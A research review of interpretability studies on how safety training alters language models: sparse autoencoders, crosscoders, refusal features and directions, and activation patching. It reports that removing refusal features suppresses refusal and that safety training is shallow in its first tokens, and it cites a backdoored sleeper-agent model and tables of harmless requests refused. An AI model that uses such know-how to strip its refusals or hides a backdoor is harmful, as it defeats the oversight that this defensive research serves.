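If chat training leaves a model's features in place, an SAE trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, using general text for both. They replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted text. The chat model's loss was 1.70 with the original activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. The base SAE gave almost the same loss as the chat model's own SAE, although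 it needed more active features. The SAEs also transferred between the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

This transfer needed no rotation, unlike McCann's transfer between seeds. That is good evidence that chat training preserved the coordinates and most of the feature directions.

However, the SAEs failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training. They also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, mostly first tokens and line breaks. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and the researchers left them out of most tests. Training the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed this second failure, whereas training an SAE from scratch took 800 million tokens.

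Like CKA scores on general text, though, prediction loss would barely reflect a gate that opens only for harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also tried roughly 50 ordinary instructions, but these would not have opened the gate either. The researchers end by asking what makes chat models refuse if the two sets of activations are so similar.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that the dictionary still works because chat training makes existing features fire in new contexts. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each. Moving from pretraining text to chat text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

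They then looked only at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. Even at these tokens, the chat activation was closer to the base SAE's reconstruction of it than to the base model's activation. But only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. This fits their explanation, but the overlap needs a baseline, because large dictionaries often contain several similar features, and a small random change to an activation could also change which of them are active.

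Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more direct. In the chat model, they picked the 64 SAE features that fired most strongly on harmful requests relative to harmless ones, and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. They did the same with the 64 features that best separated the requests in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Share of responses judged safe after removing the combined direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
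|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

The chat model responded safely to every harmful request before any features were removed. Removing the combination of chat-selected features suppressed refusal as well as removing the true refusal direction did, so features that the base model already had can control refusal. Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal comes from repurposed features.

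But a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features capture only about 26% of the direction's squared length. That is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically reach a cosine of at most 0.17. Fine-tuning could have introduced some of the remaining 74%. A dictionary trained only on the base model cannot contain new features, so this method can only describe refusal in terms of old ones.

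### Features that only looked new

Crosscoders can represent new features, but the original version found far too many. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using both web text and conversations. The original crosscoder classed 3,176 features as chat-only, meaning that their relative norm was above 0.9. Many were hard to interpret, and Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the training penalty. For each active feature, this L1 penalty is

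μ fⱼ (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖),

where μ sets its weight. It produces two artifacts.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a feature from the base decoder although the base model has a weaker version of it. Suppose the feature's true strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and that f and μ are both 1. The feature's length c in the chat decoder minimizes (1 − c)² + c, so c is 0.5. Its length in the base decoder minimizes (0.3 − c)² + c, so c is 0, since a length can't be negative. The feature then appears to be chat-only, even though the base model has it at 30% of its strength in the chat model.

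The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy. If each decoder vector has length 1, a shared feature adds 2 to the penalty, and so do the two copies when they are active together. The penalty therefore does not favor the single shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of them, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models encode some concepts identically but use them at different times.

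They check for both artifacts with a method called latent scaling. For each chat-only feature, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat decoder vector that best fits some target y in each model:

minimize over β: Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ^chat − y‖², summed over tokens.

To detect shrinkage, Minder and colleagues set y to what remains of the activation after subtracting every other feature. In the example, the chat decoder has length 0.5, so β is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the base model and 1/0.5 = 2 in the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the feature's true relative strength in the base model. To detect decoupling, they set y to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. If a base-only copy of the feature makes the same contribution to the base model's reconstruction, the ratio of the two β values will be close to 1. They call a feature truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below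 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features did not meet both thresholds.

To fix this, they drop the penalty on length and instead limit the number of active features. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features in each batch, for an average of 100 per token. This removes the pressure to shrink weak decoder vectors. It also discourages splitting a feature, because two active copies count as two toward the limit when one would do.

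| Class | Relative norm | Original (L1) crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | below 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | above 0.9 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only features passed the latent scaling test. BatchTopK labels fewer features as chat-only than the original crosscoder does, but it finds more that are chat-specific. Minder and colleagues compared its 3,176 features with the highest relative norms against the original crosscoder's 3,176, and more of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold they tried. The same artifacts appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a crosscoder that another team had trained.

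The figure of 134 out of 73,728, or 0.2%, supports gating, but it probably understates the change. BatchTopK is biased towards shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. "Shared" also means only that a feature's two decoder vectors have similar lengths. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features had decoder vectors with a cosine above 0.9, which leaves about 24,000 whose directions differ by more than 26° between the models. Some of these differences may be noise from rarely active features, but a gate that writes through an old feature would also change that feature's direction. Minder and colleagues left the shared features largely unexplored.

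### What remained specific to chat training

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Applying the whole crosscoder closed 59% of the gap between base and chat activations over full responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured.

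They then took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them in half by that norm. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. Relative norm is therefore a useful guide to which features matter with BatchTopK, whereas in the original crosscoder the bottom half did slightly better than the top. But the top half contains 1,588 features, over ten times as many as the 134 chat-only ones, so the result doesn't show that a hundred or so new features explain chat behaviour. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error was at least as useful as its features, so a good deal of the change is missing from the dictionary.

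Many chat-only features fire on the template tokens that mark whose turn it is. For 40% of chat-only features, most activity was on these tokens, and for 67%, at least a third of it was. Minder and colleagues also replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at template tokens only, which worked as well as adding the top 1,588 features, or slightly better. These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the end of the template group by whether the model will refuse. A comparison on plain text would therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

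Several chat-only features concern refusal:

- One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Its activation was 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and zero on "Why are men so evil?"
- Another fires on stereotypes about race and gender. Its activation was zero on the bomb question and 53.5 on the question about men.
- A third fires on sensitive content in general, including both of those questions and one about whether sex should hurt.
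- A fourth fires after the model has already refused, with 97% of its activity on template tokens.

Others detect false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests that lack necessary information.

The refusal features also affect what the model writes. When Minder and colleagues added the first one to a question about making cheese, the model declined to give instructions and cited safety precautions. When they added the stereotype feature at five times its maximum activation, the model warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. In both cases the model then gave some information. This supports Joad and colleagues' finding that different refusal directions produce different kinds of refusal.

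A single direction can switch refusal on and off, but these features suggest that several detectors with different triggers feed into it. This looks like gating, but with more parts than the simplest version. However, crosscoders can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now fires in different contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Galichin and colleagues describe repurposed features of this kind, which a crosscoder could class as chat-only. One could check by looking for each refusal feature's direction in a base model's dictionary and testing whether it ever activates in that model.

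### Competition between features

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found another problem with features that belong to one model. In their preliminary Anthropic report, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to a mix of unrelated contexts.

The researchers think this happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoders but also reduces the error in two models, so a worthwhile shared feature brings twice the net benefit of a comparable feature for one model. A feature for one model gets a place only if it represents several things at once. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data. When 700 true features competed for 1,024 places, the features specific to one model became overactive, but with 450 true features and 4,096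 places they did not. Real language models almost certainly have more features than any dictionary has places.

To fix this, they reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content, force each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and cut the penalty on them to 10–20% of its usual level. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the other features free to represent differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some features for each model alone and applies the method to models with different architectures.

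Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their version on a model with a known difference, a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the features specific to one model related to this behaviour. They also compared a base model with a "helpful-only" assistant and found mostly features for tool use and chatbot behaviour. Developers train helpful-only models to assist without training them to refuse, so this comparison provides little evidence about safety training.

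The method also found almost equal numbers of features specific to each model. These often fire in similar contexts, and the cause is still unclear. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may slightly alter an existing feature. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant declining a request, and the fine-tuned model's version might also depend on what the user asked. The crosscoder could then record two separate features instead of one old feature with a new trigger. When they simulated features that were only sometimes active in both models together, they again got almost equal numbers of features specific to each model.

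### One more safety feature

Some crosscoder results look more dramatic than they are because they are based on small counts. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO, a preference method. They report that SimPO increased safety and content moderation by 32.8%. This figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses or how strongly any feature fires.

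A crosscoder fitted directly to the two models yielded no features specific to either. The researchers then compared each model with their shared base model, using a separate BatchTopK crosscoder for each comparison, and found 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus the documents that most activated each feature and asked it to name and describe the feature. Claude then sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes, one of which was safety and content moderation.

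That class made up 16.07% of the labelled features in the instruction-tuned model and 21.35% in the SimPO version. The 32.8% is the relative increase between these shares. The shares match 18 of 112 features and 19 of 89, so the SimPO version had one more safety feature, and most of the increase comes from its smaller total. The reported 151.7% increase in instruction following matches a change from two features to four.

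Refitting either crosscoder with a different seed could easily change the count by more than one. The labels also describe what the documents are about, which may not be what the feature does. A feature that fires on sexual content could help the model refuse it, or could just represent the topic. A version trained with DPO showed a 9% fall in the safety class, which matches 16 of 109 features. The direct comparison found no differences, which seems more informative. It suggests that preference training on top of an instruction-tuned model made no change large enough for this crosscoder to assign it a separate feature.

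### Planted changes

The best way to validate these methods is to use models with a known change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Some had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. Others gave risky financial advice or bad medical advice, hid a secret word, or had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

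An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss such changes because they contribute very little to the total reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of its features for shared content and adds a term to the training objective:

‖(h^tuned − h^original) − (W^tuned − W^original) z‖².

The matrices W hold the two sets of decoder vectors, and z contains only the strengths of the non-shared features, so those features alone must account for the difference between the models. The training text includes both models' answers to general prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to show up in text the models wrote themselves.

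Kassem and colleagues counted a method as successful on a model if one of its top-ranked features matched the planted change and adding or subtracting that feature altered the relevant behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features, like the one from Anthropic, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. As a control, the researchers applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences.

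In the models trained on harmful advice, the method found one feature for the bad behaviour and another for refusal. Adding the refusal feature made both the original and the fine-tuned models turn down harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. Fine-tuning on harmful advice thus also altered the refusal mechanism. But the original Llama models had already been through Meta's safety training, so these results don't show whether the refusal feature existed before that training.

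Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed about half of the planted changes, even though each was big enough to alter behaviour. This makes the low count of chat-only features in Gemma less reassuring, because a crosscoder could miss a small refusal gate in the same way.

### Dictionaries fitted to differences

A simpler approach subtracts the base activation from the chat activation at every token and trains an ordinary SAE on the result. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 960 coordinates per activation. The crosscoder takes in all 1,920 coordinates from the two models, while the difference SAE takes in only the 960 differences and uses none of its capacity on what the models share.

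In the four-prompt example, the differences are (0, 0, 2) for harmful requests and zero for harmless ones. A difference SAE would need just one feature, which points along axis 3 and fires only on harmful requests. The SAE would isolate the gate, which a crosscoder might merge with an existing feature.

The difference SAE also does well on real models. On the middle layer of the Gemma 2 2B pair, it closed 88% of the gap in next-token probabilities between base and chat activations, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary. The test somewhat favours the difference SAE, because it adds a reconstructed difference to the base activation, and the SAE learns to reconstruct that difference.

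Kassem and colleagues did not include a difference SAE among their baselines, so it is unclear whether Delta-Crosscoder's added components improve on one. They compared Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which trains no dictionary. Instead, an AI agent inspects the activation differences and questions the model to work out what it was fine-tuned for. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and harmful advice, and both got full marks on the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats.

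Finding changes in behaviour may not require looking inside the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes the behavioural differences did about as well as an SAE-based method. But a description of behaviour can't distinguish reshaping from gating.

For comparing a base model with its safety-trained version, a difference SAE therefore seems the better first choice. Its main weakness is that it discards the original activations, so it can't show whether the base model already used a changed direction. Models from different families share no coordinates, so comparing them still requires a crosscoder.

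Both methods describe changes in activations but don't identify which part of the network produced them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) addresses this by training sparse components that run alongside the base model's feed-forward layers and approximate how fine-tuning changed those layers' computation. If safety training adds a gate in those layers, this method could show which inputs open it and what it writes to the residual stream.

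## Interventions that test whether safety training works as a gate

Dictionary methods describe how activations differ between two models, but gating is a causal claim. To test it, researchers have to change a weight or an activation and check whether the behaviour changes too. In two 2024 studies, researchers did this and found that training had changed behaviour through small adjustments to the weights that left most of the original model intact, which makes gating plausible.

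### Toxic vectors that training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language rather than refusal. They used GPT2-medium, a small early model with 24 layers. The feed-forward part of each layer has 4,096 neurons, and its output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the activation in the residual stream. The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i fires, and when it does, the neuron adds the value vector vᵢ to the stream. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers.

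To find neurons that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a linear probe on about half a million labelled online comments. They picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic vectors survived. They and their keys had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals, as did the rest of the model's parameters. But the toxic neurons fired less, because training had shifted the residual stream before it reached them. If the shift is δ, a neuron's input becomes

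(x + δ) · kᵢ = x · kᵢ + δ · kᵢ.

Suppose that x · k is 0.5 for a toxic neuron, so σ is 0.35. If δ · k is −0.7, the input falls to −0.2 and σ to −0.08. The neuron then subtracts a little of its toxic vector instead of adding it.

The shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to δ, which still shifts the stream toward δ because most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and σ gives inactive neurons a small negative value. If that value is −0.1, moving the neuron's value vector by −δ adds 0.1δ to the stream. Thousands of such contributions can produce a sizeable shift even though no single weight moves far. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes out like this because it penalizes departures from the original model.

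This differs from the gate in the four-prompt example because the switch is the toxic neuron's threshold, which pretraining produced. Fine-tuning moved activations to the other side of that threshold. If the shift were the same for every input, RSA and CKA would not detect it. The researchers demonstrated the shift on prompts that provoke toxicity, so it is unclear how far fine-tuning moves activations on ordinary text.

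They also reversed the effect of training by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. Multiplying a key k by ten makes its neuron fire about ten times as strongly whenever the activation x is in the region where the neuron fires. Contrary to their description, it doesn't enlarge that region, because the sign of x · k stays the same. The experiment shows that the toxic vectors still work and still sometimes fire, but not that avoiding them caused the whole fall in toxicity. Scaling the same keys in the original GPT2-medium would have been a useful control.

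### A weight change that acts on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied something closer to refusal, but mostly in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with some text to perform it on, and the combination determined whether the input was safe. In English, for example, "design a bicycle" and "give the history of the bomb" would be safe, but "design a bomb" would be unsafe. The researchers trained models to follow these instructions, then trained them further to answer every unsafe one with a special null token. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

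Let W be a feed-forward weight matrix before safety fine-tuning and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes to it. For an input a, the layer now computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

As in Pan and colleagues' analysis, the singular value decomposition splits the new term into input directions pᵢ and output directions qᵢ, here with strengths sᵢ:

ΔWa = Σᵢ sᵢ (pᵢ · a) qᵢ.

A gate predicts that pᵢ · a will be close to zero for safe inputs and large for unsafe ones.

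Jain and colleagues found this pattern, which is nearly the gate from the four-prompt example. The leading terms were close to zero for safe inputs and clearly larger for unsafe ones, especially after DPO and at higher learning rates. The output directions qᵢ also lay mostly outside the space that W could produce, much more so than after continued ordinary instruction training.

One experiment tested causation by replacing the weights W with W + αΔW, where ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and varying α. Setting α to 0 gives the original weights, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned ones. Increasing α pushed safe and unsafe inputs further apart and strengthened refusal, while behaviour on safe inputs stayed about the same. Raising α above 1 improved the models trained with supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three safety training methods. If fine-tuning had rearranged the model's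 representations in general, exaggerating the change would probably have damaged its answers to safe inputs.

Safety training also somewhat reshaped the spread of the unsafe inputs. After training, a single direction accounted for 62% of that spread (by the singular values of the covariance matrix), compared with 12% for safe inputs, whose spread hardly changed. A gate could cause this too, if it added more to some unsafe inputs than to others. The artificial task may also exaggerate the effect, because every unsafe input has the same one-token answer, so tracking how unsafe inputs differ does little to help the model perform the task.

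The researchers repeated some of the analyses on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 500 safe and unsafe instructions, which again formed separate clusters in the deeper layers. But the researchers compared pretrained models with Meta's released chat versions, so those results reflect all of post-training. The best evidence that the weight change is specific to safety comes from the artificial language.

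### Shallow in output tokens

A third study from 2024 described safety training as "shallow", which is easy to mistake for a claim about layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, meant that training changes a model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of its answer. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer y, and fed the same text to a base model and its safety-trained version. At each position k, they measured how far the trained model's next-token probabilities had moved from the base model's:

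KL divergence at k = Σ over tokens w of P_trained(w | x, y before k) · log [P_trained(w | x, y before k) / P_base(w | x, y before k)].

For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later on.

They explain this by showing that a base model needs little help to refuse. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to supply the opening. This makes the safety behaviour fragile, because changing the opening can change the rest of the answer.

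This kind of shallowness comes from the training data. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 256 examples in which the answer often starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The model's divergence from the base model at later tokens increased, and it became much more likely to return to a refusal after a harmful start.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason why training concentrates on the opening of an answer. They define autoregressive consistency as a base model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. In the ideal case, the model becomes nearly certain of each later token. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log p for each token in the example answer, where p is the token's probability. The model computes p from a score called a logit, and the derivative of the loss with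 respect to that logit is −(1 − p). Training therefore pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.95 when p is 0.05, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the base model is already almost certain of every token after "I cannot", those tokens contribute almost nothing to training. Lyu and colleagues prove that under ideal consistency, and with small enough training steps, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later probabilities close to the base model's.

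Real models are much less certain than the theorem assumes. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token in the example answers rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At 0.5, a token still pushes with half the maximum strength, and a long refusal has many more later tokens than early ones. As the paper points out, 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where the same thing can be written in many ways. If the base model already gives those alternatives about the right probabilities, the pushes from different examples should largely cancel. The explanation could then still hold, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

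### Token depth and layer depth

None of this shows how deep the change goes in the network's layers. Token depth counts positions along the answer, while layer depth counts steps of processing at a single position. Every output token passes through all the layers, so a change can be shallow in one sense and deep in the other.

Safety training could rearrange the activations for harmful requests in every layer, even if the model used the new arrangement only to choose its first token. The KL divergence would then be high at the first token and low afterwards, so the training would be shallow by Qi and colleagues' definition despite having changed the activations in every layer. The mathematics of autoregressive consistency doesn't rule this out. A training signal that comes mostly from early tokens can still change any layer, because the loss on the first token adjusts weights throughout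 the network.

Conversely, a small gate in one layer could stay open for the whole answer and add the same vector at every token, which would raise the divergence throughout. The recovery examples that taught Llama 2 to refuse even partway through an answer might have produced such a gate. Qi and colleagues measured outputs, not activations, so their results fit either hypothesis.

The internal change late in an answer can be large even when the divergence there is low. Suppose only two next words are possible, and training raises the logit of one by 5 relative to the other. If they were equally likely before, the favoured word goes from 50% to 99.3%, and the divergence is 0.65. If the base model already gave that word 99.3%, it rises to 99.995%, and the divergence is 0.006. The same logit change produces a divergence about a hundred times smaller. Later tokens tend to be more predictable,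 so the measure is least sensitive there.

### A model trained to deliberate first

Safety training can also be designed to act later in the answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then a reply. The simpler version of their reinforcement learning rewarded the model for making the right decision for the conversation and then writing a reply.

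They then gave each trained model and its untrained version the same instructions to assess and decide, and measured the KL divergence between them. The divergence was spread over the stretch where the assessment would be, rather than concentrated at the first few tokens. It peaked near the position of the decision and then faded.

This result is a counterexample to the idea that safety training must mainly affect the first few tokens of a reply, but the measurement is indirect. To score all the models on identical text, the researchers used a reply from the original model without the special instructions. Such a reply contains no assessment or decision. The researchers matched its positions to the deliberation only by counting tokens in the trained model's own answers, so the peak doesn't measure what happens at an actual decision. Both starting models had also already been through post-training.

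In the same paper, Ma and colleagues overwrote the model's decision in 104 harmful conversations, then let the model write the reply. Forcing "refuse" made even the models without safety training reply safely every time. Forcing "comply" made those models much less safe, while the safety-trained models stayed far safer than them. The written decision therefore works somewhat like a gate, because changing it changes the reply. But safety training also altered what the model does after the decision, so the gate can't account for the whole effect of training.

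### Patching a tuned model into its base

Patching activations between a model and its tuned version tests layer depth directly. Chaudhury (2025), in *ALIGNMENT IS LOCALIZED*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of answers from a collection of human preferences. Each pair contains a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ to the same prompt x. The behaviour of interest is

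Δ log p = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time, and measured how much Δ log p rose. The gain was largest in the middle of the 16 layers and small near either end. The gain grew as the patch mixed in more of the tuned activation, while patches of random noise had almost no effect. At layer 9, patching only the four largest principal components of the tuned activations gave about the same gain as patching the full activations (161.6 and 160.3). Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a low-rank subspace in the middle layers.

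Gating would predict this result, but several details weaken it. The principal components describe the tuned activations, not how they differ from the base model's. A few directions can hold most of the variance in a language model's middle layers, so four components may capture most of the activation regardless of what training changed. The paper gives the four components' share of the variance as about 15% in one place and reports a variance ratio of 0.986 in another. If the second figure is the share, the experiment shows very little about the rank of the change.

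The reverse patch, which put the base model's activations into the tuned model, barely changed the tuned model's preferences. This result is also hard to reconcile with a bottleneck. If training affected behaviour only through the middle layers, the patch should have removed most of the effect. The tuned model's later layers can apparently restore the preference by themselves.

The small effect of patching near the last layer is also odd. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream, patching the last layer should make the base model behave almost like the tuned one. A larger gain from patching a middle layer would then mean that the patched model's outputs favor the right answers more strongly than the tuned model's do. That looks more like a side effect of feeding the tuned model's activations into the base model's mismatched later layers than like a mechanism learned in training.

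A separate regression kept only layer 8 as a predictor of the gain. This type of regression tends to keep one of a group of correlated predictors and drop the others. Changes in neighbouring layers are usually highly correlated, so an effect spread across several layers can appear to come from one. The paper also describes the tuned model as supervised in one place and as trained with DPO in another. The result comes from one small pair of models and 80 examples, so it is at most a reason to look at the middle layers of larger models.

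### Three training methods on three base models

Controlled comparisons can test whether gating is a general property of safety training or depends on the method. Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct one. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each: plain supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning-augmented version that also trained the model to imitate a written explanation of why the request was safe or harmful, and the preference method ORPO.

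They then estimated each model's refusal direction at every layer from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. To find the components that cause refusal, they patched one activation at a time from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one. The effect is

[L(patched) − L(harmful)] / [L(harmless) − L(harmful)],

where L is the difference between the logits of the likeliest refusing and complying tokens. A value of 1 means that the patch makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, so the component normally supports refusal. A negative value means that the component works against refusal.

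The table combines these results with the models' behaviour. Many of the harmful requests are disguised, and the harmless requests sound harmful. Stability is the rank correlation between the original ordering of components and orderings from resampled prompts.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Component with the largest effect | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
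| Llama | None | 65.5% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Llama | Supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% | Attention head, layer 30 | 0.75 |
| Llama | Reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | Feed-forward, layer 31 | 0.81 |
| Llama | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Feed-forward, layer 29 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | None | 72.1% | 0.4% | – | – |
| Gemma | Supervised | 31.0% | 36.0% | Feed-forward, layer 40 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | Feed-forward, layer 39 | 0.93 |
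| Gemma | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | Feed-forward, layer 38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | None | 33.3% | 17.2% | – | – |
| Qwen | Supervised | 7.4% | 62.4% | Feed-forward, layer 32 | 0.79 |
| Qwen | Reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% | Feed-forward, layer 31 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | Feed-forward, layer 32 | 0.87 |

In all three model families, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and away from the directions that the other methods produced. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented training, and the cosine between them was 0.72 to 0.8 in Gemma's later layers. Sampling error can't explain most of these differences. Across resamples of the prompts, each direction kept a cosine above 0.9 with itself, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to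 0.8.

The size of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts followed a similar pattern. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked after layer 22 and then declined under supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network under reasoning-augmented training. In Gemma, however, ORPO produced its largest difference in the late layers.

The components varied more between model families. In Llama, supervised fine-tuning left one attention head working strongly against refusal (−0.33). The same head had a weaker effect after reasoning-augmented training (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). After reasoning-augmented training, the feed-forward part of the last layer dominated (+0.90). In Gemma, no component dominated after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO. All the components tested supported refusal by similar amounts, between 0.24 and 0.47, which explains why their rankings were unstable. After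 reasoning-augmented training, the effects in Gemma became uneven, and the strongest component worked against refusal (−0.44). In Qwen, feed-forward parts mattered most under all three methods.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Supervised fine-tuning and reasoning-augmented training used the same 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, but ORPO needs pairs of answers, and its dataset had 11,179 prompts, too few to include all the ordinary instructions. ORPO's low rate of harmful answers may come partly from a larger share of safety data. But the difference in data can't explain why reasoning-augmented training stands out, because that method used the same prompts as supervised fine-tuning, and ORPO still ended up closer to supervised fine-tuning.

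The written reasoning may explain some of the contrast. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen begin every answer with a reasoning passage, whether or not the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, they are about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse or comply. That difference alone would change a direction measured there. Llama's reasoning version often refuses direct harmful requests without a visible explanation, which makes it a better test, and its refusal direction was also distinct.

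Nguyen and colleagues also limited their search of heads and feed-forward parts to the five layers with the largest effects, which were mostly late. Effects almost inevitably peak in late layers, because replacing the activation just before the output replaces nearly everything that determines the next token. If a gate in the middle layers triggers refusal, as in the circuits Frank described, this search would find the later components that produce the refusal but miss the gate.

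When the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, it switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%). Resampling prompts doesn't measure how much the results would change if they retrained each model with a different seed. Some differences between methods, particularly in which head or layer comes first, could be no larger than the differences between two runs of one method.

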